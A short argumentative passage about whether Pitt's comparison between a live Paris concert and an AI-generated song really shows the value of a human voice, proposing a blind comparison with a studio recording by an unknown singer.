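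The Paris concert is a stronger case for Pitt, but it differed from an AI song both because the performers were human and because he was watching them live. A perfect recording of Yorke singing Gaye would also have fallen short of being there. To isolate the value of the human voice, Pitt would have to compare the AI song with a studio recording by a singer he had never heard of, without knowing which was which.
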